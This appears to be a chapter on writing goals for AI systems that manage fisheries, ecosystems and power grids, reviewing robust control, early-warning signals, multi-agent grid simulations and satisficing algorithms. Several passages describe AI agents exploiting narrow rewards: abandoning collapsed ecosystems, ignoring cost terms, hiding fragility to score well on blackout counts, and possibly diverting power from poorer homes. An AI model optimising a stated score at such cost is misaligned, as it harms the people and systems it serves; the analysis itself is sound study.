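People generally want a managed system to be predictable, and a goal can easily reflect that. The sample fishery goal given earlier included a preference for steady catches over erratic ones. *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) argues that suppressing natural variation tends to make an ecosystem less resilient, meaning less able to absorb a shock.

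*The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox, 2016) presents Holling and Meffe's argument and two similar ones as a chain of causes. Managers treat a complicated problem as simple and well defined, pick one or two outputs to maximise, and impose enough control to keep those outputs steady. The control suppresses processes that the system depended on. Shocks then do more damage, and the managers respond with more control. Holling and Meffe add that early success makes matters worse, because agencies cut research and monitoring while people invest in the expectation that the stability will last.

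Forest fire control is a documented case. Small fires burn off dead wood and undergrowth, so fuel accumulates in a forest where crews put out every fire. Holling (1981) compared fire control with the control of the spruce budworm, an insect that kills balsam fir. In the short term, fires became less likely and large stands of fir stopped dying suddenly, but both policies left forests highly vulnerable to fires or outbreaks larger and costlier than any before. *Climate, Environment, and Disturbance History Govern Resilience of Western North American Forests* (2019) likewise describes forests that were naturally resilient to wildfire before intensive management and fire suppression began.

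The toy fishery shows that a preference for steady catches can have a similar effect. At a stock of 86,000 tonnes, a fixed catch of about 3,450 tonnes equals a catch of 4 per cent of the stock. The threshold is at 71,000 tonnes with the fixed catch but at 64,000 with the percentage catch, because boats then take less when there are fewer fish. Keeping the crews' income steady therefore reduces the stock's safety margin.

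In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) modelled a polluted lake, a harvested population and a grazed rangeland. They found that continuous efforts to reduce variation over two to four years can make an ecosystem fragile in the long run, partly by removing pressures that would have built its tolerance of stress.

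Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that managers should retain the critical types and ranges of natural variation. The rule is hard to write into a goal because somebody has to decide which variation is critical, and the forest managers would presumably have chosen wrongly. Cox also warns against reading the theory as a condemnation of all central control, some of which is unavoidable or even desirable. People in a town next to a forest, for example, have good reason to put out fires at its edge. If an AI system's goal penalizes variation, the penalty needs its own justification, and it matters whether it applies to variation in the catch, the income or the stock.

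### Reinforcement learning near a tipping point

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) used TD3, an algorithm that does not build a model of its environment, to train neural networks on two simulated problems.

In the fishing problem, the agent saw the size of the stock each year and set a quota. Its reward was the catch, with later catches discounted. Mathematicians had already shown that the best policy is to catch nothing when the stock is below a target, 0.5 in the simulation's units, and to catch everything above the target when it is larger. The agent had no access to the growth equation but earned practically the same total reward as this policy over 100 runs. It kept slightly more fish in the water than the best policy and set quotas that were too low when the stock was very large. Such stocks were rare in the simulation,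 so these mistakes barely reduced its reward.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then tested what quotas the agent would have set for Argentine hake between 1986 and 2014, when the stock fell markedly. It recommended much smaller catches for most of the period and eventually a closure. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can know whether the stock would have recovered. The exercise also gives the agent the stock sizes that resulted from the historical catches, although its own quotas would have led to different ones.

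No exact solution exists for the tipping-point problem. An ecosystem starts in a good state while its environment slowly deteriorates, as under a warming climate. A single number describes the environment. It starts at 0.19, and when it passes about 0.215 the ecosystem drops to a much poorer state. Recovery then requires bringing the number all the way back to 0.165. Each year the agent observes the ecosystem and chooses how much conservation effort $A_t$ to make. Its reward is

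$$bX_t - cA_t^2$$

where $X_t$ is the state of the ecosystem, $b$ the benefit per unit and $c$ a cost factor. Because the cost rises with the square of the effort, three units of effort in one year cost three times as much as one unit a year for three years.

The researchers compared the agent with a rule of thumb that exactly cancels each year's deterioration. This rule leaves the ecosystem as close to the tipping point as it was at the start, even though it sounds like perfect conservation. Random disturbances eventually pushed most of the simulated ecosystems under this rule past the tipping point, and the fixed effort was too weak to bring them back. The agent made a large effort at first, which moved the ecosystem further from the tipping point. It did worse than the rule of thumb for a long time but overtook it by about the 200th step. It made no effort when the ecosystem was in very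 good condition and increased its effort sharply near the tipping point. When an ecosystem collapsed, the agent usually made the effort needed to restore it.

In 3 of 100 runs, the ecosystem deteriorated so far that the agent gave up on it. The agent had not failed to learn, because the reward as written does not require the ecosystem to survive, and when the ecosystem's condition is close to zero, restoring it may lose more reward than it gains.

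The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because a rule that first moved the ecosystem to a safe state and then kept it there would have been a harder test. The researchers expect that better policies than the agent's exist.

The agent wasn't given the equations, the position of the tipping point or the rate of deterioration, but it trained in a simulator that contained the tipping point. Such agents typically train for thousands to millions of steps, so it could make simulated ecosystems collapse as often as it needed to learn where the tipping point was. Although algorithms of this kind are called model-free, the simulator contained a model, and the people who built it already knew about the tipping point. If they had used a formula without one, the agent would not have learned to avoid it. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues accept this condition when they write that the approach works if simulations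 of the possible mechanisms are available.

### Uncertainty about the growth curve itself

Boettiger and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need a simulator with a threshold in it. It uses a Gaussian process to represent uncertainty about the whole growth curve, whereas ordinary methods use a fixed formula for growth and treat only its parameters as uncertain. The Gaussian process covers a huge family of smooth curves and gives more weight to those that pass near the data.

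The influence of an observation fades with distance. If $\ell$ is the distance over which the curve typically changes, an observation at distance $d$ has the weight

$$e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$$

which is 0.61 at a distance of $\ell$, 0.14 at $2\ell$ and 0.01 at $3\ell$. Suppose that there is just one exact observation. At a distance of $\ell$, the predicted value is 61 per cent of the observed one, and the standard deviation is already 79 per cent of what it would be without any data. At $2\ell$ the prediction is close to a guess. A fitted Ricker curve, by contrast, is about as confident at stock sizes that nobody has ever seen as it is among the data.

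The researchers then calculated the harvest policy with the highest expected discounted catch, averaged over all the curves. The policy avoided small stocks because they might not grow back. Over 100 simulated runs, it earned almost as much as a manager who knew the true model, and it never pushed the stock over the threshold. The result held in 96 other scenarios with different parameters and amounts of noise. Fitting the correct formula to the same 40 years of data worked less well in the main example, because the resulting policy caught too few fish.

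The method is cautious partly because of an assumption. Away from the data, its predictions drift towards a starting guess, or prior, which here was a stock of zero. A manager who started from an optimistic curve would get less protection in the region where it matters. Boettiger and colleagues acknowledge that the prior can strongly affect the best policy. They see this as an opportunity to include biological knowledge, but someone still has to choose how pessimistic to be about conditions that nobody has observed.

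The method can handle a threshold the manager never thought of, as long as it shows up as an odd shape in the growth curve. It has more trouble with a missing variable, because no single curve can describe a fishery where next year's stock depends on what skippers conceal as well as on this year's stock.

An AI system that knows about a threshold may also still fail to protect the stock. In Boettiger and colleagues' model, once the stock is below the threshold and bound to die out, taking all the remaining fish immediately gives the highest catch, and the policy based on the true model does this. That may be right for someone who wants only fish to eat, but it is another reason to write a limit on the stock into the goal.

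### Caution

*Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) gives the best-known argument for caution. Suppose a policymaker wants to move some quantity from 0 to 1 with a push of size $u$. The result is $mu$, where the effect $m$ is uncertain, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The loss is the squared distance from the target.

1. On average the push moves the quantity to $u$, so it misses the target by $1 - u$. This contributes $(1-u)^2$ to the expected loss.
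2. The result also varies around that average with a variance of $0.5^2u^2$, so a bigger push means a less predictable result.
3. The expected loss is the sum, $(1-u)^2 + 0.25u^2$.
4. It is lowest where its slope, $-2(1-u) + 0.5u$, is zero, which gives $u = 1/1.25 = 0.8$.

A full push of 1 would hit the target on average, with an expected loss of 0.25. The push of 0.8 falls short on average, but its expected loss is only 0.20. If the gap to close is $x$, the average effect $k$ and its variance $\sigma^2$, the best push is

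$$u = \frac{kx}{k^2 + \sigma^2}$$

*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes the central banker Alan Blinder's advice to work out the right policy as if there were no uncertainty, "and then do less". Blinder considered the advice very wise but admitted that the result is not robust.

In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) explains why whether uncertainty calls for a smaller push depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the policymaker is sure of the push's effect but unsure about an outside disturbance, a smaller push doesn't help, because the disturbance is the same whatever the push. Uncertainty can also call for a larger push, partly as insurance, when the push works best in conditions that would otherwise be worst. In Brainard's problem, if the covariance between the push's effect and the outside disturbance is −0.4, the best push is $1.4/1.25$,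 or 1.12.

Thresholds raise another difficulty, because doing less is safe only if doing nothing is safe. In a fishery, doing less means killing fewer fish, but in the deteriorating ecosystem it means letting the system cross the threshold. A goal that calls for caution should therefore specify the outcome to avoid, since a general preference for small actions can make that outcome more likely.

Brainard's calculation needs a mean and a variance for every effect, and nobody can supply these for an effect they haven't thought of. Caution may still help by accident. In the earlier fishery without a threshold, a limit of 10,000 tonnes and 2,000 tonnes of unreported landings destroyed the stock. Suppose the manager had doubted the survey, or had some other reason for caution, and cut the limit by a fifth to 8,000 tonnes. The stock would have stayed level even if the manager never suspected any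 unreported landings. With 3,000 tonnes of unreported landings, the same cut would only have delayed the loss of the stock.

### Planning against the worst nearby model

Barlevy illustrates worst-case planning with an old puzzle. A hiker wakes up in a forest one mile from a long straight road and doesn't know which direction it is in. If the hiker walks a mile out and then around a circle centered on the starting point, they will reach the road within 7.28 miles. A better path reduces the maximum to 6.40 miles. The hiker can choose that path without knowing how likely each direction is.

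Hansen and Sargent (2014), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, apply similar reasoning to policy. The planner has one main model but suspects that it is wrong in some way he can't describe, so he considers all the models within a certain distance of it. The distance is relative entropy, which is small if data from one model could easily have come from the other. QuantEcon's lecture *Robustness* describes the search for a policy as the planner's game against an imaginary opponent who picks the most damaging model nearby. The planner chooses the policy that does best against this opponent.

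A one-step example shows the effect. Inflation is one point above its target, and according to the main model a push of size $u$ will leave it $1-u$ above. Pushing costs $0.5u^2$. The opponent can shift the result by $w$ but pays a penalty of $\theta w^2$ for moving away from the main model:

$$\min_u \max_w \left[(1 - u + w)^2 + 0.5u^2 - \theta w^2\right]$$

The opponent's best reply is $w = (1-u)/(\theta-1)$, provided that $\theta$ is greater than 1. The planner takes this reply into account and chooses:

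| Penalty $\theta$ | Opponent's shift $w$ | Planner's push $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (complete trust in the main model) | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

Here, a planner who trusts the model less pushes harder, which is the opposite of Brainard's advice. The opponent can enlarge any inflation that the planner leaves, so the planner does better to leave less. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, lists three early studies of monetary policy that found the same pattern: Sargent (1999), Giannoni (2002), and Onatski and Stock (2002).

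Barlevy argues that strong action is a feature of those models, not of worst-case planning in general. In Brainard's problem, for example, suppose the effect of the push is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which gives the same mean and standard deviation as before. A planner who minimises the worst miss pushes by 1, which is more than Brainard's 0.8 but the same as a planner with no uncertainty. If the effect could instead be anything from −0.2 to 2.2, the worst-case planner does nothing, because any push might make things worse.

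The approach has one advantage: it can protect against feedback that nobody has imagined, because the manager doesn't have to specify why the opponent shifts the result. A manager who allows for unexplained losses of 2,000 tonnes a year is protected against losses of that size whether they come from unreported landings, disease or seals.

The method's weakness is that the planner must decide how far the opponent may move from the main model. The hiker knows the road is exactly one mile away, but Barlevy points out that in economics both the main model and the distance are partly arbitrary. One suggestion is to include every model that past data can't easily reject. That works badly near a threshold if the planner expresses the limit as a typical yearly error. In the toy fishery, the formulas with and without a threshold differ by 190 tonnes at a stock of 95,000 tonnes but by 10,000 tonnes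 at a stock of 50,000. A limit based on errors from years when the stock was healthy would exclude the collapse, but if the limit were wide enough to include it, the planner might have to forbid almost all fishing.

### Learning from deliberate experiments

Adaptive management treats each policy as an experiment. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed the idea in books published in 1978 and 1986. Managers write down what they expect a policy to do, choose policies partly for what they can learn from the results, measure what happens, and revise the model and the policy. A manager of several similar lakes could set a different catch limit on each. If one stock reacted badly, the others would remain, and the manager would have learned something about all of them.

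The most useful experiment on a fish stock can also be the most dangerous, and an ocean has only one cod stock of its kind. Boettiger and colleagues recount Walters's long-standing argument that managers should fish a newly exploited population down to very low levels and then let it recover, because this would show how it grows at every size. They agree that it would, but call the policy rather risky if there may be a tipping point. In the earlier table of measurements, five measurements at 60,000 tonnes provide as much information as 1,250 at 90,000, but a stock of 60,000 tonnes is only 10,000 tonnes above the level at which it would collapse even without fishing.

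Adaptive management has been much harder to practise than to recommend. An experiment on a whole ecosystem takes years, needs expensive monitoring, and risks some people's income for knowledge that may benefit others. Institutions also make it harder. The agencies Holling and Meffe described stopped monitoring when control seemed to be working, which is when an unnoticed change can do the most damage.

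AI systems trained in simulation don't remove this problem, because only trials in the real fishery can reveal what the simulator leaves out. A goal can allow for such trials, for instance by letting the AI system give up 2 per cent of the yearly catch to gain information. Without such an allowance, a system that maximises the catch has a reason to experiment only if it calculates that the knowledge will increase the catch by more than the experiment reduces it.

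Unlike caution or worst-case planning, learning can reveal a feedback effect that nobody imagined. When results repeatedly differ from the forecast, the model is missing something, even if the manager does not know what. However, the effect must appear in something the manager measures while there is still time to reverse course.

### Early-warning signals

A system's ordinary fluctuations may show that a threshold is near, even if a manager can't find the threshold by experiment. As a system approaches a threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the toy fishery with a threshold, half of a small disturbance fades in 1.4 years when there is no fishing. This takes 3.7 years at a yearly catch of 3,000 tonnes, 6 years at 3,500 tonnes and 18 years at 3,800 tonnes. Slow recovery also makes each year's stock more similar to the last. With random disturbances every year, the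 correlation between one year's stock and the next is 0.60 with no fishing, 0.83 at a catch of 3,000 tonnes and 0.96 at 3,800 tonnes. A manager can calculate this correlation without any model of the fish, and so could in principle use it to detect an approaching threshold that nobody had thought of.

*Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* tested the idea in simulated landscapes. Recovery always slowed as the harvest approached the point of collapse, but individual readings varied widely with the disturbance's location and size. Averaging over many disturbances gave a clear trend, which a manager who can observe only a few may not see.

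Short records are a serious problem for fisheries, where a survey gives one number a year. Suppose a manager compares two periods of 20 years each and raises the alarm if the correlation has increased by at least 0.23, the true increase between no fishing and a catch of 3,000 tonnes. By a rough calculation, chance alone would set off the alarm nearly one time in five in a fishery where nothing had changed. The manager would also miss about half of the real increases. Raising the alarm at a smaller increase would catch more of them but cause more false alarms, and survey errors would make both problems worse.

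Some errors would remain even with perfect data. Clusters of warm years make a stock's size more similar from one year to the next, which can look like an approaching threshold when there is none. One very bad year can push a stock over the threshold before any slowing in its recovery becomes visible. Successful management can also hide the warning signs. Carpenter and colleagues found that reducing short-term variation cancels signs of declining resilience. An AI system that resets the stock to the same level every year would leave almost no evidence of how quickly the fish recover on their own.

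A false alarm reduces the crews' income for a few years, but if a warning is missed, they can lose the fishery. Most people would therefore accept several false alarms to avoid one miss. How many to accept is a value judgment, and the written goal has to specify the number.

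## Several controllers with separate goals in one power grid

Several organizations share control of a power grid, whereas one agency can set the catch limit for a whole fishery. Power companies decide how much electricity to generate, other firms buy it for thousands of customers, and a grid operator keeps the grid within its physical limits. If each uses an AI system, those systems have separate goals.

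### What a grid operator has to achieve

A grid operator has four main tasks:

- Supply has to equal demand at every moment, including the power that the lines lose as heat. If demand is higher, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls.
- No line may carry more than its limit for long. An overloaded line eventually disconnects itself, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. This is a cascading failure.
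- The grid has to survive the loss of any one component. Two parallel lines with a limit of 100 megawatts each can therefore carry only 100 megawatts between them, because either must be able to take over from the other.
- Costs should be low. CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, from a Washington think tank, puts the cost of congested lines in the United States at over $20 billion a year. When lines are full, operators have to run expensive standby plants while cheaper power elsewhere goes unused.

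The first three tasks are limits, and only the fourth is a quantity to minimise. If $P_i$ is the output of power station $i$ and $C_i$ its cost, the goal is

$$\min \sum_i C_i(P_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i P_i = D + L, \quad |f_\ell| \le F_\ell, \quad |f_\ell^{(k)}| \le F_\ell$$

Here $D$ is demand, $L$ the losses, $f_\ell$ the flow on line $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ its limit. The flow after component $k$ fails is $f_\ell^{(k)}$, and the last condition must hold for every $k$. Without that condition, an AI system would cut costs by filling both parallel lines to 100 megawatts, and nothing would go wrong until a line failed.

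### How the competitions scored a grid

In the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, participants submitted AI agents that controlled a simulated grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) says that the competitions ran every year from 2019 to 2023. The first used a small grid with 20 lines. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), its score added up the spare capacity on all lines and fell to zero after a blackout. In the score, spare capacity on lightly loaded lines could therefore partly make up for a line close to its limit.

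Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe a harder competition from 2020. Agents acted every five minutes for a simulated week. They could rearrange the connections between lines, which was cheap, or change what power stations produced, which was expensive. The run ended as soon as any customers lost power. The score for each week followed this scale:

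| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate blackout | −100 |
| As good as an agent that never acts | 0 |
| No blackout all week | 80 |
| No blackout, and operating costs a further 20 per cent lower | 100 |

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks of the competition, with averages of 59 and 51 over 24 test weeks. The team trained its agent on a very simple reward, the length of time without a blackout. The organisers' goal also included reducing costs, but the participants pursued only the avoidance of blackouts, and no agent earned any of the last 20 points. Marot and colleagues wonder how hard the cost task is and how large an incentive it needs.

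The score also left out several things that matter on a real grid:

- The size of a blackout. Real operators sometimes cut off one district to save a region, but here the loss of a single district ended the run.
- Losses that could have happened. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. An agent could score well in a week when the loss of some other line would have caused a blackout.
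- Who loses power. RAND, a US research institute, warns that an AI system might divert power away from older, less efficient homes if this improved the grid's performance.
- Anything that happens after the week ends.

### Why preventing small blackouts can lead to large ones

Over years, a grid's owners respond to its failures. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, study this response with a simulation called OPA. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020) gives a typical set of rules:

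1. Demand grows a little every day, by 2 per cent a year in total.
2. Each line has a small chance of failing on any day.
3. The simulation distributes power over the remaining lines. If some overload and fail, it recalculates until the cascade stops.
4. After a blackout, engineers repair the lines that failed or overloaded and increase their capacity the next day.

Growing demand pushes the grid towards its limits, and upgrades move it away from them. The grid settles where the two effects roughly balance, close to the point where large cascades become possible.

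A toy grid with invented numbers shows what happens when a controller prevents small failures. Ten identical lines share a city's supply equally, and each can carry up to 100 megawatts. Small local failures start when each line carries 80 megawatts, and each failure prompts an upgrade, so the load per line stays near 80. If one line fails at that load, the other nine carry about 89 megawatts each and the city keeps its power.

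Now an AI system reroutes power so well that the small failures stop. Nobody upgrades the grid, and demand keeps growing by 2 per cent a year. After six years each line carries 90 megawatts. From then on, the loss of any one line overloads all the others. An AI system scored on the number of blackouts would have scored very well throughout those six years.

Dobson and colleagues found that an upgrade that at first makes blackouts rarer can later make large ones more frequent. Newman, Carreras and colleagues studied such side effects of measures against blackouts in a simulated grid with continuing upgrades (*Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*). Controlling forest fires can have a similar effect.

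Large blackouts are common enough for this to matter. In North American records, the frequency of blackouts falls roughly as a power of their size. With an exponent of −1.2, within the range of estimates, a blackout 100 times as large is about 250 times as rare. If damage is proportional to size, the large blackouts do 40 per cent as much total damage as the small ones. They may well do more, because a long regional blackout also stops water pumps, trains and telephones.

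The evidence for OPA's explanation is weaker than the evidence that large blackouts occur. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) compares OPA's cascades with recorded line failures, using settings based on the western North American grid. *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, by Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, tests OPA on a much more detailed model of the same grid. A good match supports OPA, but other mechanisms can produce similar statistics. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) finds too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves in this way, and cites a rival explanation that the pattern comes from the uneven distribution of demand.

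Even the distribution of blackout sizes depends on the model. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, note that some later studies found very small and very large blackouts, with few in between. Their own simulations produce either pattern, depending on how much overload the lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. Real planners also add capacity based on forecasts, without waiting for a failure, which should weaken any tendency for preventing small blackouts to cause large ones. The simulations are therefore a plausible warning, but nobody has shown this effect on a real grid.

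### RAND's grid of AI and non-AI operators

The competitions gave one agent control of the whole grid. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues simulated a grid with many controllers in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper from January 2025. Some controllers run generators and choose how much power to produce. The others are load aggregators, which buy power for groups of consumers and choose how much to take.

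A generator's payoff is minus its production cost, and an aggregator's is the benefit of the power it supplies to consumers. Every operator also pays a large penalty $\lambda|M|$, where $M$ is the mismatch between supply and demand on the whole grid. Social welfare is

$$\Phi = \sum_{\text{aggregators}} U_i(P_i) - \sum_{\text{generators}} C_i(P_i) - \lambda |M|$$

where $P_i$ is now the amount of power that operator $i$ produces or takes, and $U_i$ is the benefit of that power. If one operator changes its decision and the others don't, its payoff changes by the same amount as social welfare. An operator therefore can't gain by making the system worse, which is about as good as separate goals can be.

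At each step, the simulation cuts some operators off from communication at random and picks one operator to reconsider its decision. That operator chooses action $a$, which would give it the payoff $u(a)$, with a probability proportional to $e^{Tu(a)}$. Good actions are much more likely than bad ones, especially when $T$ is high, but bad ones remain possible. The researchers modelled four ways in which AI could help:

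| AI capability | How it works in the simulation | Result as AI spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | AI operators consider every possible action, others only actions close to their current one | More runs drift to a worse equilibrium |
| Speed | AI operators get more chances to act | Welfare rises to a stable level |
| Reliability | AI operators are half as likely to lose communication | Welfare rises to a stable level |
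| Better selection | AI operators have a higher $T$ | Welfare rises to a stable level |

They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each capability and adoption level. With wider choice and three AI operators of each type, welfare rose quickly and stayed around −16,000, close to the best level in any run. With six or more of each type, welfare rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it then fell towards about −4.5 million.

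Tapia and colleagues attribute the drift to occasional bad decisions. An operator that can choose any action sometimes makes a large mistake. The next operator may be unable to correct it because it is the wrong type, its own limits prevent a big enough change, or it makes a mistake too. Operators without AI stay close to their current output, so their mistakes are small and others can easily make up for them. They keep the system steady, and it performs well until too many operators can choose any action.

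According to the working paper, AI systems could harm the grid in this way if a significant share of operators use them, their actions are unconstrained, and there is some chance of clearly inefficient decisions.

The harm in the second condition comes from a wide choice of actions combined with occasional mistakes, which can occur without AI. When the researchers re-created the original version of the game, in which no operator had AI and all could consider every action, many runs also ended near −4.5 million, and none of those recovered. Good AI systems would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the main runs changed only one capability at a time, so they don't show whether such systems would still cause trouble when given a wide choice of actions.

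The researchers are careful about how far the result extends. They tested one algorithm, could not fully reproduce the results of the study that introduced it, and did not model overloaded lines or cascading failures. They also measured success only by total welfare. RAND circulates working papers to invite informal peer review, and this one may not have been formally reviewed.

### The price of anarchy

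The price of anarchy is the gap between the best possible outcome and the outcome when everyone decides separately. Economists and computer scientists often express it as a ratio between the best outcome and the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own decision. Tapia and colleagues suggest that the gap between their two welfare levels may be a price of anarchy, but say it could also come from their settings.

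A smaller example shows how operators with good goals can get stuck. Two power stations, A and B, have to supply 10 units between them. Each station's cost is the square of its output, and both pay a penalty of 50 for every unit of mismatch. The cheapest solution is 5 units each, which costs 50 in total. Suppose that A produces 9 and B produces 1, for a total cost of 82:

- If A produces one unit less, it saves 17 but pays a penalty of 50.
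- If B produces one unit more, it spends another 3 and also pays 50.
- If they do both at once, they save 14 and pay no penalty.

Every split that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium here, because neither station gains by changing its output alone. In the worst equilibrium, A produces everything at a cost of 100. This is 50 more than the lowest possible cost, which gives a price of anarchy of 2. The loss occurs even though neither station's goal contains a mistake and each station is doing the best it can given the other's output.

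A goal that works for one controller can also fail when many controllers pursue it. Suppose an AI system in each of a million homes runs a 2-kilowatt water heater in the cheapest hour of the night. In one home, this lowers the bill and slightly helps the grid. If all the systems pick the same hour, they add 2,000 megawatts of demand, and the grid may be most strained in that hour. Testing one home's system would not reveal this problem, however long the test ran. AI traders that all sell at once create a similar problem for a central bank.

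### Comparing the remedies

Giving all controllers the same goal helps when one operator profits at another's expense, but it wouldn't help the two power stations. Even if both minimised the total cost plus the penalty, either one would increase that sum by changing its output alone. With a smaller penalty of 10 per unit, A would cut its output from 9 to 5 and B would then raise its own from 1 to 5, which is the best solution. Until B did so, however, the grid would be short of 40 per cent of its power.

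Another remedy is to limit what each controller may do. Tapia and colleagues suggest restricting the range of actions, using AI only at less critical points in the grid, or requiring safeguards and human oversight. When they restricted all operators to actions close to their current one, no run collapsed, but welfare settled at about −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but far worse than −16,000. Limits can keep the grid from falling into a bad equilibrium, but they don't help it get out of one. The best results came when a few operators had a wide choice of actions and many had a narrow one, a mixture that would be hard to maintain if every company wanted to be among the few.

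A coordinating layer can do that, because it can tell several controllers to move together. In the example, a coordinator would order A and B to produce 5 units each, although A could produce 10. Grid operators already do something like this when they decide which stations should run. The coordinator needs to know everybody's costs, and companies may misstate theirs. An omission in its goal also affects the whole grid. If its goal were to minimise the number of blackouts each year, it could postpone upgrades, as the AI system in the ten-line example did.

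Coordination works best when combined with limits on local controllers. The coordinator finds combinations of actions that separate controllers would miss, and the limits keep local mistakes small enough for the coordinator to correct.

### How much of this exists in 2026

Most AI in power grids still advises people or helps them plan. CSIS describes the tools as promising but at the pilot stage. It cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 per cent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning and 54 per cent for grid development, but only 23 per cent for daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice.

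*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory report by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector. Large utilities can test several tools, but small ones often buy a finished product and have little power to get the supplier to change it. Small utilities therefore probably also accept whatever goal the supplier chose. The report says AI may need a fallback system and a manual mode for actions with serious consequences, such as automatic protection of equipment.

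In July 2026, the Department of Energy selected 278 research projects for the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up science with AI (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Selection opened negotiations but didn't commit the department to funding the projects. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the programme's grid work includes tools to manage operations and support operators in real time, and faster studies of whether the grid can take new connections. One of the July projects is a planning tool that compares thousands of scenarios for demand, technology and extreme weather (T&D World, *DOE Selects ASU to Lead Genesis Mission Project for Grid Resilience Initiative*).

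A larger award followed in September. ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory and its partners will get $14.2 million over three years for an AI model of the US grid. The model should run a billion simulations of new demand in a day. Brookhaven already uses a similar model to look for places where data centres could connect. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* reports Brookhaven's claim that this model does in minutes what used to take months. This is planning work, so people still have time to check the results.

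AI systems already act more independently on the customers' side. RAND describes some that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings and others that move electricity use to cheaper hours. In a simulation of one very cold week in Europe, the heating and cooling systems more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. The systems that moved electricity use hardly changed prices, but they improved reserves and reduced sharp swings in demand. Both kinds can change demand without asking the grid operator, so separate AI goals may start to conflict in customers' buildings before they do in the control room.

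## Goals set as acceptable ranges instead of maxima

Most of the AI systems described so far try to maximize a score. A goal can instead set an acceptable range, where any outcome within the range counts as success. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice satisficing, in which people look for an option that is good enough and then stop. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of a foraging animal, which needs enough energy to survive the night rather than the most it could get.

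On the farm described earlier, output and soil health compete for a budget of 10, and an AI system that maximises output leaves the soil bare. If the goal is instead an output between 4 and 6, an AI system that has reached 6 gains nothing by taking more from the soil, even though the goal still doesn't mention soil. A goal of "at least 4" protects the soil less, because it removes the reward for raising output to 10 but still permits it. How much soil health remains then depends on how the AI system picks among acceptable outcomes.

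The range also has to be achievable. Shinriki and colleagues study a learning rule that scores each option by subtracting the required level from the option's average result, then multiplying the difference by the option's share of past trials. The learner picks the option with the highest score. Suppose two harvest rules succeed in 60 and 40 per cent of years. If the required success rate is 50 per cent, the learner settles on the better harvest rule. If it is 80 per cent, both fall short, and the formula implies that the learner keeps using the worse one a third of the time indefinitely. If it is 30 per cent, both are good enough, and the learner may settle on the worse one. In the researchers' simulations, adjusting the required level based on results reduced the loss.

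### An algorithm for several measures

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, apply the idea to several measures at once. The user lists evaluation metrics, which are quantities that matter for the task but that nobody necessarily wants more of. The user also supplies an aspiration set, which contains every acceptable combination of their expected totals. One of their examples is an order for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. With $o$ oranges, $a$ apples and a cost of $c$, the set is

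$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \ge 0,\; c \le o + a = 10\}$$

A goal can be specified as a set of acceptable combinations of quantities, such as euros and oranges, without deciding how many euros an orange is worth. The set must be convex, which means that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

The algorithm plans with a model of the system and works as follows:

1. It finds a few reference policies, one more than the number of metrics, whose results mark out a region of totals that it can certainly reach. With one metric, these are the policies with the lowest and the highest expected total.
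2. In each state, it picks one candidate action freely and one more for each reference policy, to pull the totals in that policy's direction.
3. It gives each candidate its own acceptable set, which is a copy of the current set, shifted and if necessary shrunk until the action can achieve it.
4. It draws a candidate at random. The probabilities keep the average inside the current set and make the free choice as likely as possible.
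5. It observes what happens, works out an acceptable set for the new state, and starts again from step 2.

Suppose the total catch over two seasons should be between 9 and 11. The first season brings 8 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the weather. The boats can catch up to 10 in the second season after a good first one, and up to 6 after a bad one. The algorithm sets the new target at the same relative position within the range still possible, so it aims for 4 to 6 after a good season and 2 to 4 after a bad one. The expected total is then between 9 and 11, as required, but the actual total is never in that range. It is 12 to 14 if the first season is good and 6 to 8 if it is bad. Aiming for 2 after a good season and 6 after a bad one would give 10 every time, but the algorithm only guarantees that the average total is in the range.

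Many actions usually qualify, because the algorithm doesn't have to maximise anything. Dima and colleagues use this freedom, in step 2, for additional criteria:

- Variance: prefer actions that make the total more predictable.
- Information: prefer actions that improve the model.
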